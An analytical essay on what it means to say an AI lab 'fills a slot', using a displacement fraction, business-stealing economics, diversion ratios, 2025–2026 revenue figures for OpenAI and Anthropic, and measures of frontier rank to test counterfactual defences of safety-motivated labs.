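# What an AI lab replaces: four meanings of "slot" in counterfactual arguments

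## What it means to say that an AI lab fills a slot

In debates about AI safety, people sometimes defend a company that builds very powerful AI by claiming that it fills a slot. They mean that a position in the industry exists whether or not this company takes it, and that a developer less worried about the dangers would otherwise take it. On this view, the company replaces a worse actor and doesn't increase the number of developers. Critics reply that the company has made the race to build powerful AI bigger and faster. The two sides have argued for years, often without settling what the slot is.

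Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states the defence briefly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants its models to have. Anthropic grants that its position looks peculiar, since it regards AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. It calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have labs that put safety first working at the frontier than "cede that ground" to developers who care less about it.

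Read literally, the "ground" is the frontier, the edge of what AI can currently do, but a company cannot hold an edge or hand it over. The word might mean a commercial position, since Askell and colleagues go on to describe commercial success as central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. It might equally mean technical rank, or the influence itself. "Cede" is also slightly odd, because it means giving up ground one already holds. The sentence therefore fits an existing company that is wondering whether to withdraw, but not one that was never founded.

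The condition that powerful AI is "coming regardless" can mean that, whatever Anthropic does, it will arrive eventually or that it will arrive at the same time. The second, stronger reading is hard to reconcile with a concession by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a leading company can pull others toward better practice with more force, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

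People who make the argument also disagree about who would take the lab's place. For Askell and colleagues, it is less careful developers in general. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is concerned with authoritarian states, and writes that not building the technology forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Nate Soares, a critic who posts as So8res (2026), describes the companies' excuse in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* as the claim that they cannot stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. Some versions of the argument are about keeping a lead in time. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it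 just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts in practice to an openly nationalist race. An American competitor with somewhat weaker safety practices is a very different successor from an authoritarian state, and a reader who accepts the argument about one has no particular reason to accept it about the other.

### The companies

In the industry's usage, an AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models. A frontier lab is one whose best models are among the most capable in the world. A safety-motivated lab is a frontier lab whose founders say that reducing AI risk is a main reason it exists. The term applies whether or not they have reduced any risk.

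Anthropic is the safety-motivated lab that people argue about most. Its founders had been leaders at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). The mid-2026 commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI, and the contest between them as "too close to call". Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Chinese developers, who are somewhat behind. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

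The order of AI labs by revenue can change fast. *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites third-party tracking data that put OpenAI's revenue at about three times Anthropic's in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI.

### Displacement

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a stated decision had gone the other way. Nobody observes it, so every claim about a slot depends partly on reconstructing it. The relevant part here is displacement, which is how much a lab's presence reduces what other developers have or do.

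Displacement is easier to compare across cases as a fraction of the lab's own size. Call this the displacement fraction, d:

d = (what other developers lose because the lab exists) ÷ (what the lab itself has)

Take an invented lab with 1,000 researchers.

- d = 1: other developers have 1,000 fewer researchers than they would have had, and the world total is unchanged.
- d = 0.5: other developers have 500 fewer, and the world total is 500 higher.
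- d = 0: other developers have just as many as they would have had, and the world total is 1,000 higher.

So a lab adds (1 − d) times its own amount to the total. When d is 1, the lab has completely replaced someone else, and "filling a slot" is an exact description. When d is 0, the lab's whole amount is added to the total.

How high d must be for the defence to work depends on how much safer the lab is than the developers it displaces. As a crude model, suppose that risk rises in proportion to the amount of work, and that a unit of the lab's work carries a fraction s of the risk of a unit of its rivals' work. Each unit of the lab's work then adds s units of risk and removes d, so total risk falls only if d is greater than s. A lab half as dangerous per unit as its rivals needs d above 0.5. A lab that is only a tenth safer needs d above 0.9, which is close to full replacement. The proportionality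 is surely wrong in detail, since a catastrophe may depend on one system and not on the volume of work, but the model does show why a defender who argues that "we are more careful than they are" also needs a view about d.

The value of d can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in October 2024, left in 2026 no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. The reasons given in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* include Anthropic's competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Zarkesh also says that Anthropic sped up Chinese developers through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Zarkesh is right, rivals do more work on AI capabilities because Anthropic exists, so d is negative for the amount of such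 work. Zarkesh offers an insider's judgement and no measurement, but treating the slot as fixed would rule out this possibility from the start.

Amodei relies most on an effect that d misses entirely. In the November essay, Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the idea of a "Race to the Top", in which the company would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract talent that rivals would then have to compete for. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made the difference, and reports that those companies then tend to become much more interested in it. Amodei explicitly denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

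An argument of this kind does not need a slot. A lab that displaced nobody (d = 0) could still lower total risk if it made every other developer sufficiently more careful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long case against the company's approach, acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But a lab can also influence others for the worse. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example leads others to copy the racing as well as the example. Anyone who defends a lab on these grounds has to weigh its good influence against its bad influence, and showing that somebody else would have held the lab's place does not help with that comparison.

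The 1,000 researchers in the illustration stood for a quantity, and the word "slot" does not fix which quantity it is. At least four are in use:

- The slot can be a share of market revenue, meaning the part of customers' spending on AI that goes to one lab and would otherwise go to another.
- It can be a leading place, meaning membership of the small group of most capable developers, whether one counts by rank or by distance from the leader.
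- It can be a portion of the input pool, meaning the people, computing hardware and money available for frontier AI development.
- It can be a chance of being first, meaning the probability that a given developer is the first to build a system able to cause a catastrophe.

One lab can have a different d for each.

### Which decision, and when

Even if everyone agrees to talk about revenue, or about researchers, the value of d is undetermined until someone specifies which decision goes the other way and when. At least four such decisions come up in arguments about Anthropic, and people easily switch between them because all four sound like "a world without Anthropic", or one with less of it.

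The most sweeping alternative is that the lab was never founded. Amodei frames the original case this way, as a comparison with the overall risk "if we didn't exist". The founding was about six years ago, so almost everything since then could have gone differently. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI, or left and started something else. Investors would have had a different set of companies to choose from, and rivals would have faced different pressure. This is the right comparison for judging whether the founders chose well, but it also takes the most guesswork, because guesses about later years depend on guesses about earlier ones.

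Closing the lab today differs from never having founded it, because its staff, chips and customers already exist and would go somewhere, quite possibly to competitors only months behind. Closing it also wouldn't reverse its past effects, such as the research it has published or any acceleration of the race. Someone can therefore regret that a lab was founded and still consistently oppose shutting it. Zarkesh comes close to this position, finding the company's net impact hard to justify but saying it is now in an "extraordinary position to positively influence" how AI develops. In the letter, Zarkesh urges former colleagues to trust competitors more and does not ask them to close the company. Someone could also consistently approve of the founding and think the lab should now close.

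A company that pauses keeps its staff, its customers and its existing models. How much it gives up depends on what it pauses and for how long. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that opponents attack a version hardly anyone should want. In the version Irving defends, a lab announces that it has stopped capability research, or at least its frontier training runs. It defines the pause on its own terms, moves people to safety work and products without firing them, and resumes training if the others do not follow. The last condition makes a large difference to displacement, because rivals have only a limited time to take what the lab gives up.

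Irving was answering Alexander's essay against "SURA", which stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Buterin summarizes SURA as advice to individuals: someone who works at a frontier company and believes it is being reckless should leave and explain their concerns to the media and to governments. Irving's reply discusses a company's decision to halt training. The term has come to cover both one employee's resignation and one company's halt, which are very different counterfactuals.

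There is now a real case at the mild end. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, until at least January. Amodei puts the delay at at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial in a race with gaps of a few months. The same essay contains the statement that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with the delay, since the statement concerns AI development as a whole and the delay concerns one stage of one company's next model. Readers will see a contradiction if they apply the word "pause" from the statement to the delay, or if they miss the distinction Amodei drew in September, when he used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not halting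 training.

Refusing a single investment is the narrowest of the four decisions. It is also where the confusion has left the clearest trace.

### The Amazon thread

Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon had agreed in September 2023 to invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic up front, and possibly $2.75 billion more. Members of an online forum argued about whether this was bad news. One member thought it wasn't, because without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into some company indifferent to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In this member's view, Anthropic was in effect taxing money that was going to flow into AI anyway and spending the tax on alignment. The member guessed that the tax took very roughly half of the money.

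Another member replied that there would probably have been no such company. The member argued that Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's early success in scaling up its GPT models, and that without them no outsider would have come close to competing with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nothing to invest in. Someone asked what would have stopped a new company from hiring people away from the top labs. Someone else suggested xAI and Inflection as alternatives, but suspected that they had started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the competition. The reply was that ChatGPT would have prompted them to start regardless. Only then did it become clear that one person was imagining a world where Anthropic existed but turned Amazon down, while the other was imagining a world without Anthropic.

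Both could have been right. If Anthropic had declined the deal in September 2023, xAI and Inflection would already have existed, and Amazon would still have wanted AI models to sell. The chief executive of its cloud business told an interviewer at the time that its strategy was to offer customers a choice of models. It is reasonable to guess that Amazon would have funded another developer or an internal team. If nobody had founded Anthropic, the first question is whether xAI and Inflection would exist, which depends on how much they were a reaction to Anthropic. The people in the thread disagreed about both the industry's history and Amazon's spending plans, but treated these as a single disagreement.

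The tax argument leaves out the possibility that Anthropic, after declining Amazon's deal, might have raised the same sum from another investor. The refusal would then have done Anthropic little harm, and Amazon could have used its money to strengthen a rival. How plausible this is depends on when Anthropic declined. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and Fortune reported that Anthropic would now name Amazon's cloud unit its "primary training partner". The two companies had by then worked together for a year, so declining this investment would have been a different decision from declining the first.

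### Compared with OpenAI, or with nothing

In August 2026 a commenter made a related argument to Anthropic's critics. Showing that Anthropic sped up AI capabilities does not show that its influence has been bad overall, the commenter argued, because the alternative to Anthropic is OpenAI, not "nothing". The commenter imagined a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, at the frontier and OpenAI perhaps pulling ahead. Would that world have as much cooperation with the British government's AI testing institute, as many safety evaluations, or the hundreds of billions of dollars in safety funding that the commenter expects? The commenter said they were unsure whether Anthropic had been good on balance, and wanted critics to compare the real world with a likely alternative instead of an ideal one.

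That much seems right, and it is enough to answer any argument that rests only on "they accelerated capabilities". But "OpenAI" tells us little about what a world without Anthropic would be like, and it relies on several assumptions. In this sketch, removing Anthropic leaves only the two companies that were at the frontier anyway, and no less careful newcomer takes its place. The worry is therefore about what OpenAI does with less competition, rather than about another lab filling Anthropic's slot. A critic could answer that a race between two companies is slower than a race between three.

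The sketch also takes OpenAI roughly as it is today. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Had they stayed, OpenAI might have been more cautious, or they might have lost the internal arguments and helped it go faster. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is also partly a response to competition from Anthropic, which made it more careful according to Amodei and more hurried according to Zarkesh. Using today's OpenAI as the baseline means assuming that these effects are small or cancel out, and the commenter gave no reason to think so.

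Finally, the comparison applies only to the decision to found the lab. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still be the company it is today, free to bid for Anthropic's staff and customers, rather than the company it would have been if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

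## A share of market revenue

Revenue is the easiest kind of slot to picture, partly because companies report it every quarter. If customers will spend a fixed amount on AI, every dollar a careful lab earns leaves one less for careless labs. A lab's revenue slot is the part of its sales that customers would have spent with other AI developers if the lab had not existed. It equals the lab's revenue multiplied by d, the displacement fraction, so a lab with sales of $10 billion and a d of 0.3 holds a slot of $3 billion.

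### Percentages and dollars

People usually discuss revenue as market share, and the shares in one market must add up to 100 percent. If a newcomer goes from nothing to 30 percent, everyone else's combined share falls from 100 to 70, whether the newcomer reduced their revenue or increased it. Anyone who measures displacement by market share will therefore always find full replacement.

Suppose two companies divide a market worth $100 billion a year, one selling $60 billion and the other $40 billion. A third company enters. Some years later the market has doubled to $200 billion, and the entrant has 30 percent of it, or $60 billion. If the two older companies have kept their relative sizes, the larger now sells $84 billion and the smaller $56 billion. Their shares have fallen from 60 and 40 percent to 42 and 28 percent, but each sells 40 percent more than before.

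It is tempting to conclude that the entrant displaced nobody, but that doesn't follow either. The older companies' past sales are one thing, and what they would be selling today without the entrant is another. Together they now sell $140 billion, and d depends on what that figure would otherwise have been:

| Older companies' sales today without the entrant | Their loss because of the entrant | d |
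|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $60 billion | 1 |
| $170 billion | $30 billion | 0.5 |
| $140 billion | none | 0 |
| $120 billion | a gain of $20 billion | −0.33 |

All four rows fit the same sales records, so choosing between them requires knowing how much of the growth the entrant caused. It may well have caused some. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), an economic model of how developers decide what to train, assumes that demand rises with a model's quality because customers can use a better model for more tasks. Under that assumption, a lab that improves on the best available model would enlarge the market. But if a rival would have made the same improvement three months later, most of that growth would have happened anyway.

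### Business stealing

Economists call the loss that a new company inflicts on existing ones the business-stealing effect. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, define it by what happens once everyone has adjusted to the newcomer: the effect is present if each existing firm then sells a lower volume. They wanted to know whether a market that anyone may enter ends up with too many firms. In their model each firm pays a fixed cost to set up and then competes with the others, all selling the same product. One more firm changes the total benefit to society, W, by

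W′(N) = π + N(P − c′) × dq/dN

where N is the number of firms, π the entrant's profit, P the price, c′ the cost of making one more unit, and dq/dN the change in each firm's output when another firm enters. With business stealing, dq/dN is negative. The entrant's profit then overstates what it adds, because some of that profit comes from sales that other firms would have made. The resulting bias can be large. In one simple version, where three firms would be best for society, seven enter.

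The same kind of market gives a value for d. Suppose buyers would take 12 units if the product were free and one fewer for every dollar on the price, and production costs nothing. Two firms, each choosing its best output given the other's, each sell 4 units at $4 and earn $16. If a third joins, each firm sells 3 units at $3 and earns $9. Together, the two older firms sell 2 fewer units than before, and the entrant sells 3, so d is about 0.67 in units. They also earn $14 less between them, and the entrant earns $9, so d is about 1.6 in dollars.

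So even an entrant with an identical product takes fewer sales from its rivals than it makes, because the lower price brings in extra buyers. The rivals' revenue can still fall by more than the entrant earns, because they earn less on everything they continue to sell. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recent recovery. An AI lab that forces such cuts may reduce a rival's revenue even as people use the rival's models more than before.

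AI models are not identical, and variety has the opposite effect. Customers gain from having another kind of product to choose from, and the entrant doesn't collect all of that gain as profit. Mankiw and Whinston show that this can outweigh business stealing, so that too few firms enter. In a footnote, they also mention entry that raises existing firms' sales. Anthropic may have had a similar effect on OpenAI. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said Anthropic's success had shown her the power of selling through other companies' clouds, and that she expected this to help OpenAI strongly in 2027. If she is right, some of OpenAI's future sales will result from following Anthropic's example.

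One shouldn't adopt the economists' verdict along with their concept. When Mankiw and Whinston call entry excessive, they mean that firms waste money on setting up, and their calculation doesn't include danger. They also treat stolen business as the part of an entrant's success that adds nothing to society, whereas for someone using the slot argument to defend a safety-motivated lab, it is the whole attraction.

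### Where the customers would go

Regulators who review mergers use the diversion ratio to measure how closely two companies compete. If a company raises its price and loses 100 sales, of which 40 go to a particular rival, the diversion ratio to that rival is 0.4. The same ratio can be calculated for a product that disappears altogether. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in sales withdraws its models. Its customers then spend $4 billion with one competitor, $2 billion with another and $1 billion on models whose weights anyone can download, and they stop spending the other $3 billion on AI. The ratios to other developers add up to 0.7, which is d for the lab's revenue.

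The separate ratios are more useful to the safety argument than their sum, because it matters a great deal whether the $4 billion goes to a developer nearly as careful as the lab or to one that hardly tests its models. But a small price rise drives away only customers who were nearly indifferent, and they may choose different alternatives from loyal customers, who would leave only if the product vanished. Ratios measured today also reflect today's competitors, so they help predict what would happen if the lab closed but are of little use for estimating what would have happened if it had never been founded.

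Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) gives some of the first evidence on diversion between AI models. It uses three months of daily usage data from early 2025, covering 249 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models. The study tracks how usage of other models changed when a new one came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but usage of comparable models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta didn't visibly change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparison models lost usage, although Gemini soon overtook them all. Fradkin suggests that Gemini greatly expanded the market.

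This looks like evidence for a low d, but I-was-flat is a weak alibi on a platform that is growing this fast.

Total usage on OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day during those months. A model whose usage stayed level while the platform grew fivefold may have missed a large gain it would otherwise have made. Fradkin also notes that the method fails if a release draws people from elsewhere, since a customer who left ChatGPT to try Gemini on OpenRouter would look like new demand.

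Fradkin also found that apps typically used several models at once, which suggests a high d. Two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek. Customers who already run a rival's model alongside Claude could move their spending to it quickly. So even if a model took little business from its rivals when it launched, most of its customers might move to those rivals if it disappeared.

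*State of AI* (2026), a later and much larger study of OpenRouter, found almost no relation between a model's price and its usage, and concluded that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand. That would fit a market where models are poor substitutes and diversion is low. But expensive models are often better, and a comparison across different models can't separate price from quality. As Fradkin says, doing that would require observing demand while the price of a single model changed.

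A convincing estimate would need records of what individual customers spend on every AI product, including the direct contracts and consumer subscriptions that OpenRouter never handles, and on alternatives to AI such as hiring staff. It would also need events that make one lab's models more expensive or unavailable for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as outages or a shortage of computing capacity. Customer bans might also work. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If Anthropic banned these customers, what they bought next would be direct evidence of diversion, though from an unusual group.

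*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate how listening and revenue change with the number of stations. A similar estimate is harder to make for AI, which has no comparable set of separate markets because the same few labs sell across much of the world.

### Revenue in 2026

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has not gone public, so its figures come from what it told investors on November 10. Journalists learned these from people familiar with the matter and, for the losses, from documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives both companies' third-quarter results. The table adds earlier quarters, including some approximate figures calculated by subtraction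 or from growth rates.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 73% |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 55% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 37% |

OpenAI's figure for 2025 is based on 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's revenue in its latest quarter was about 2.6 times that of the same quarter a year earlier. The Straits Times describes the increase as "nearly threefold", which would make the 2025 figure a little lower.

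In a year, OpenAI's share of the two companies' sales halved while its sales more than doubled. Someone who looks only at the last column will think that Anthropic replaced OpenAI, while the dollar figures alone suggest that it displaced no one. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have sold $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $9 billion, and the table is compatible with both guesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have competed directly in the third quarter. OpenAI's growth rose from 18 percent to nearly 50 percent as Anthropic's fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models did worse in practice relative to its rivals', and also mentions claims that demand is usually weak at that time of year. If the quality explanation is right, some customers choose between the two companies, and d is above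 0 for those customers. We can't tell from the totals how many there are, because Anthropic still added more than $5 billion in sales.

The two columns also use different accounting. Anthropic counts sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some partner sales. The difference is not trivial, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, according to Nolan. It probably doesn't change the order, because the marketplaces would have to keep more than 80 percent of that money to bring Anthropic's third quarter down to $10 billion. But the marketplace sales make it less clear who counts as a rival. Google presumably keeps a cut when a customer buys Claude through its cloud, so some of the revenue that Claude takes from Google's own models goes back to Google.

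None of these reports gives a comparable figure for Google, Meta or xAI, so nobody can use them to calculate a share of the whole market.

杨 reports Friar's statement that businesses and consumers now each supply half of OpenAI's revenue. Friar said that sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and sales to consumers had risen 20 percent, which implies that business sales grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion. Businesses supply a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the filing that 11,900 customers bring in more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. InterCapital, an investment firm and so a weaker source, puts the business share at about 85 percent. If that held in the third quarter, Anthropic sold roughly $14 billion to businesses, nearly three times as much as OpenAI. The companies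 overlap less than their total revenues suggest, because consumers supply about half of OpenAI's revenue but only a small part of Anthropic's.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads and edits a program's files and runs tests until the work is done. The business of selling coding agents hardly existed a few years ago. Anthropic's is called Claude Code.

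This seems to be the clearest case of a lab that fills no slot, because rivals can't lose sales in a category where they had none. Some of the money presumably came from budgets for programmers and conventional software, and would have stayed there if no coding agent had been good enough.

But other labs were also making models that could write code. If customers started buying coding agents because models in general had become good enough, a rival would soon have opened the market and would now be making most of Anthropic's sales. On this account, d was near 0 at first and has been rising since. OpenAI now sells in the same category, and Friar named coding among the products behind the growth in its business sales. Alternatively, Anthropic may have taught companies to trust coding agents and shown competitors that companies would pay for them. In that case, part of OpenAI's coding revenue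 exists because of Claude Code, and d could be below 0.

The main question is how long the category would have taken to appear without Anthropic, and Anthropic's present share of the category doesn't help answer it. The state of rivals' unreleased coding products at the time would be much better evidence. So would whether companies that temporarily lost access to Claude Code switched to another agent or went back to writing the code themselves.

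### From lost sales to lost research

Even if someone did all this work and found that a safety-motivated lab takes a lot of revenue from less careful rivals, it would not follow that the rivals do less research on dangerous capabilities. The safety argument needs this further step because revenue itself harms nobody, but the step often goes unstated.

The step also requires knowing how much a rival cuts its research spending when it loses a dollar of sales. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion, spends $4 billion of it on research and has a d of 0.5 for revenue, so its rivals lose $5 billion in sales. If they cut research by 20 cents for each lost dollar, their research spending falls by $1 billion and the worldwide total rises by $3 billion. The displacement fraction for research is then 0.25, half the fraction for revenue. If investors make up the rivals' losses in full, it is 0.

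There is a reasonable case that the link is strong, because training needs computing power and customers increasingly pay for it. According to Tully, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion and its computing costs were $5.6 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense with revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, which suggests customers have paid for most of what it has spent so far.

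Sales also affect what investors will pay. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, estimated that an earlier $965 billion valuation of Anthropic made sense only if the company's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Investors who think this way will give less to a company that is losing customers. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* gives a related reason why sales matter, since a developer that chooses its training to maximise profit gains less from a better model if fewer people will buy it.

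OpenAI's accounts are the main evidence against a tight link. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about twice what it earned. Investors cover the gap. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, about enough for one such quarter, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By then it had trailed Anthropic in revenue for two quarters. Those investors were paying for sales they expected in later years, and a company that has fallen behind can argue that it needs more research money to catch up. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising profits.

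Losing customers may even leave a company with more capacity for research. Tully reports that Anthropic has infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion and that it can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. A developer with commitments like these has to pay for the chips whether or not customers use them. If it loses some customers to a competitor, it can use the idle chips to train its next model or to run models that it keeps for internal use.

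## A place among the leading few developers

A company can lose customers and still be one of the most capable developers in the world. Defenders of safety-motivated labs often care more about that standing than about sales. Only a few developers really matter, the argument goes, so at least one of them should be careful. But people measure a place among the leading few in three ways:

- Rank is a lab's position in a list of developers ordered by their best models.
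- The count is the number of labs within a stated distance of the leader, such as three months.
- The lead is the distance between the leader and the lab in second place.

### Third place refills itself

Suppose lab A is the most capable of five labs, and B, C, D and E are 1, 2, 7 and 9 months behind it. One of the five closes overnight, and the others carry on as before.

| | All five open | C closes | A closes |
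|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in third place | C | D | D |
| Labs within three months of the leader | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Labs within six months of the leader | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Lead over the second lab | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

When C closes, D becomes third without hiring anyone, training anything or getting any closer to A. Counting places by rank gives full replacement, a d of 1, because any list of three or more labs has a third place. Market shares mislead in the same way because they always add up to 100 percent. The three-month count gives a d of 0, because no lab has advanced to where C was.

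The count can mislead in the same way. When A closes, B becomes the leader and every other lab is a month closer to the lead. D is now six months behind and joins the six-month group, again with no change in its own work. The real change is that the best model in the world is a month less advanced than it would have been.

Showing that D has replaced C's work requires evidence that D did something it would not otherwise have done, such as hiring C's researchers, renting C's chips or starting a training run earlier. D may well do such things, but a new ranking is not evidence that it has.

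Rank matters when other people use it to decide who gets something. If a government asks the three most capable developers for advice, D gets the place that C leaves, and d is 1 for that place. A defender who worries about what D would tell the government has a sound argument, but it concerns D's influence, which can grow while its research stays the same. Even influence may not depend on a fixed number of places. Amodei writes in a footnote that the "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

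Many people once believed that Anthropic would settle for a place among the leading few developers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls hearing, in various wordings, that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and complains that it never corrected this impression. It is unclear whether anyone strictly promised this. Even a lab that kept such a promise could speed up the race, because staying just behind the leader shortens the leader's lead, which may make the leader hurry.

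### Three months or seven

In 2026 people disagreed about whether Elon Musk's xAI still belonged to the leading group. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*, someone posted that xAI and Meta were seven months behind the frontrunners. Musk replied that xAI would catch up within the year and then pull so far ahead that it would take a space telescope to see who was second.

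One member of an AI risk forum thought xAI was no longer a frontier lab. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, along with much of the technical talent, and the company had not produced a frontier model for some time. Another member preferred to estimate that xAI was three months behind the leaders, rather than seven. If it were seven months behind, Grok 4.20, released in March 2026, would only match what the leaders had in August 2025. But xAI had been a leader in July 2025, and Grok 4.20 scored close to the best models on two well-known tests of abstract reasoning. The member acknowledged that xAI might have tuned its models to such tests, but rivals had matched an earlier Grok's result within about four months, so tuning was unlikely to have produced a false lead longer than that.

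That last step weakens the case more than the member seems to have noticed, because a false lead of four months is the difference between being three months behind and being seven months behind.

The two members were also measuring different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the laggard's current one, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach the leaders' current level. If a lab matches the frontier of three months ago but improves half as fast as the frontier did, it needs six months to get to where the leaders are today. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast. Test scores bear on the backward-looking gap, while the departure of 11 co-founders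 bears mostly on the forward-looking one. A slot argument needs the forward-looking gap, because it depends on how soon somebody else would get to where the missing lab had been.

Even the backward-looking gap jumps about. A calculation posted to a forum in 2026 used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate how many months each lab was behind the trend of the best models:

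| Lab | Closest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months behind (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months behind (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 month behind (July 2025) | 11.5 months behind (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind (February 2025) | 7.1 months behind (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months behind (January 2025) | 11.9 months behind (December 2024) |
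| Alibaba | 3.3 months behind (July 2025) | 10.0 months behind (April 2025) |

A lab falls a little further behind every day until it releases a model, which can close months of the gap at once. Google and Anthropic each went from about seven months behind to roughly level within a month, and xAI gained more than ten months between April and July 2025. Of these six labs, only OpenAI was never more than six months behind, so a strict six-month rule would have excluded the other five, including Anthropic, from the frontier at some point. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 1.8 months behind at its closest, which is similar to Anthropic's 1.2.

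### Who is in the group now

In August 2026, many observers still counted two leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) refers to an OpenAI–Anthropic "duopoly". *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026) covers the recovery of xAI and Meta that month, but quotes a fund manager who wouldn't say either had caught up and a Meta employee who said the company still felt behind.

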